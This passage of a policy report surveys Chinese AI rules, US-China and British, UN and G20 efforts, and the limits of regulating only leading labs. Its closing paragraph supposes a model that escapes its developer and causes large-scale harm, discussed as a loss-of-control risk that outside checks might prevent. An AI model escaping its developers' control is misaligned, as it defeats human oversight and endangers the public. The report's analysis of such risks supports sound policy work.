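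China does regulate its developers, though mostly against other dangers. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep out content that the state forbids and uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, many of them political or commercial, and sets a minimum of 90% acceptable answers on a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

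Chinese officials can thus keep a chatbot from the public, a power that American law does not clearly provide. But the 2023 measures exempt research and products that a company does not offer to people in China, so they do little to slow a developer's internal work. A national framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control but is only guidance. In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that these would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempt technology already released as open source. None of these measures amounts to a compulsory wait or a test for catastrophic abilities, so the argument's third assumption is largely right for now.

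### Agreements between countries

At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House says "Super Intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not oblige either government to restrain a developer.

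Britain wants a broader pact. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
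- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Hassabis endorsed the call, but the compact is so far an aim. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, but has not proposed a penalty. He called for one set of global standards at the United Nations in September, hours after Trump had rejected global controls there, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Wingate (2026) reported that month, in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, that Britain had not signed a declaration led by Finland that called for human control and mandatory measures before release.

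UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Only governments can bind themselves to such a framework. On 24 November, he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He had already warned in September that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem.

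Neither these measures nor the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 yet puts a legal duty on developers. The agreement between Washington and Beijing goes furthest because each government has publicly made the other a specific promise, though only to hold talks.

### What a rule for the leaders would still achieve

A law that bound only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably cover most new dangers at first, because new abilities tend to appear in their models first. It would not cover them for long, because present evidence suggests that someone could download a model with much the same ability three to seven months later.

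According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That decision could not keep the ability from attackers permanently, but it gave defenders five months to find and fix flaws before a similar model was available to download.

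Whether such a delay is enough depends on how quickly people can prepare. A software company can fix a serious flaw in days, and most of its customers might install the fix within a few months, though hospitals with old equipment may need years. Defences against a new biological weapon could also take years, since they may require vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation. The rule therefore protects people better against hacking than against engineered disease.

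A rule for the leading companies could do more against loss of control than against hacking, because hackers can wait for a free equivalent of a leading model. A model that escapes its developer does harm from wherever it is, and the first one able to do so on a large scale will probably be in a leading company's laboratory. Outside checks could prevent that first disaster and produce safety methods that other developers could copy, but they would not make those developers use the methods when they reached the same level a few months later. Burnham hopes for an agreement in 2027, and Guterres's deadline is in November of that year, so a model trained today could have an open-weight equal before either effort produces a rule.
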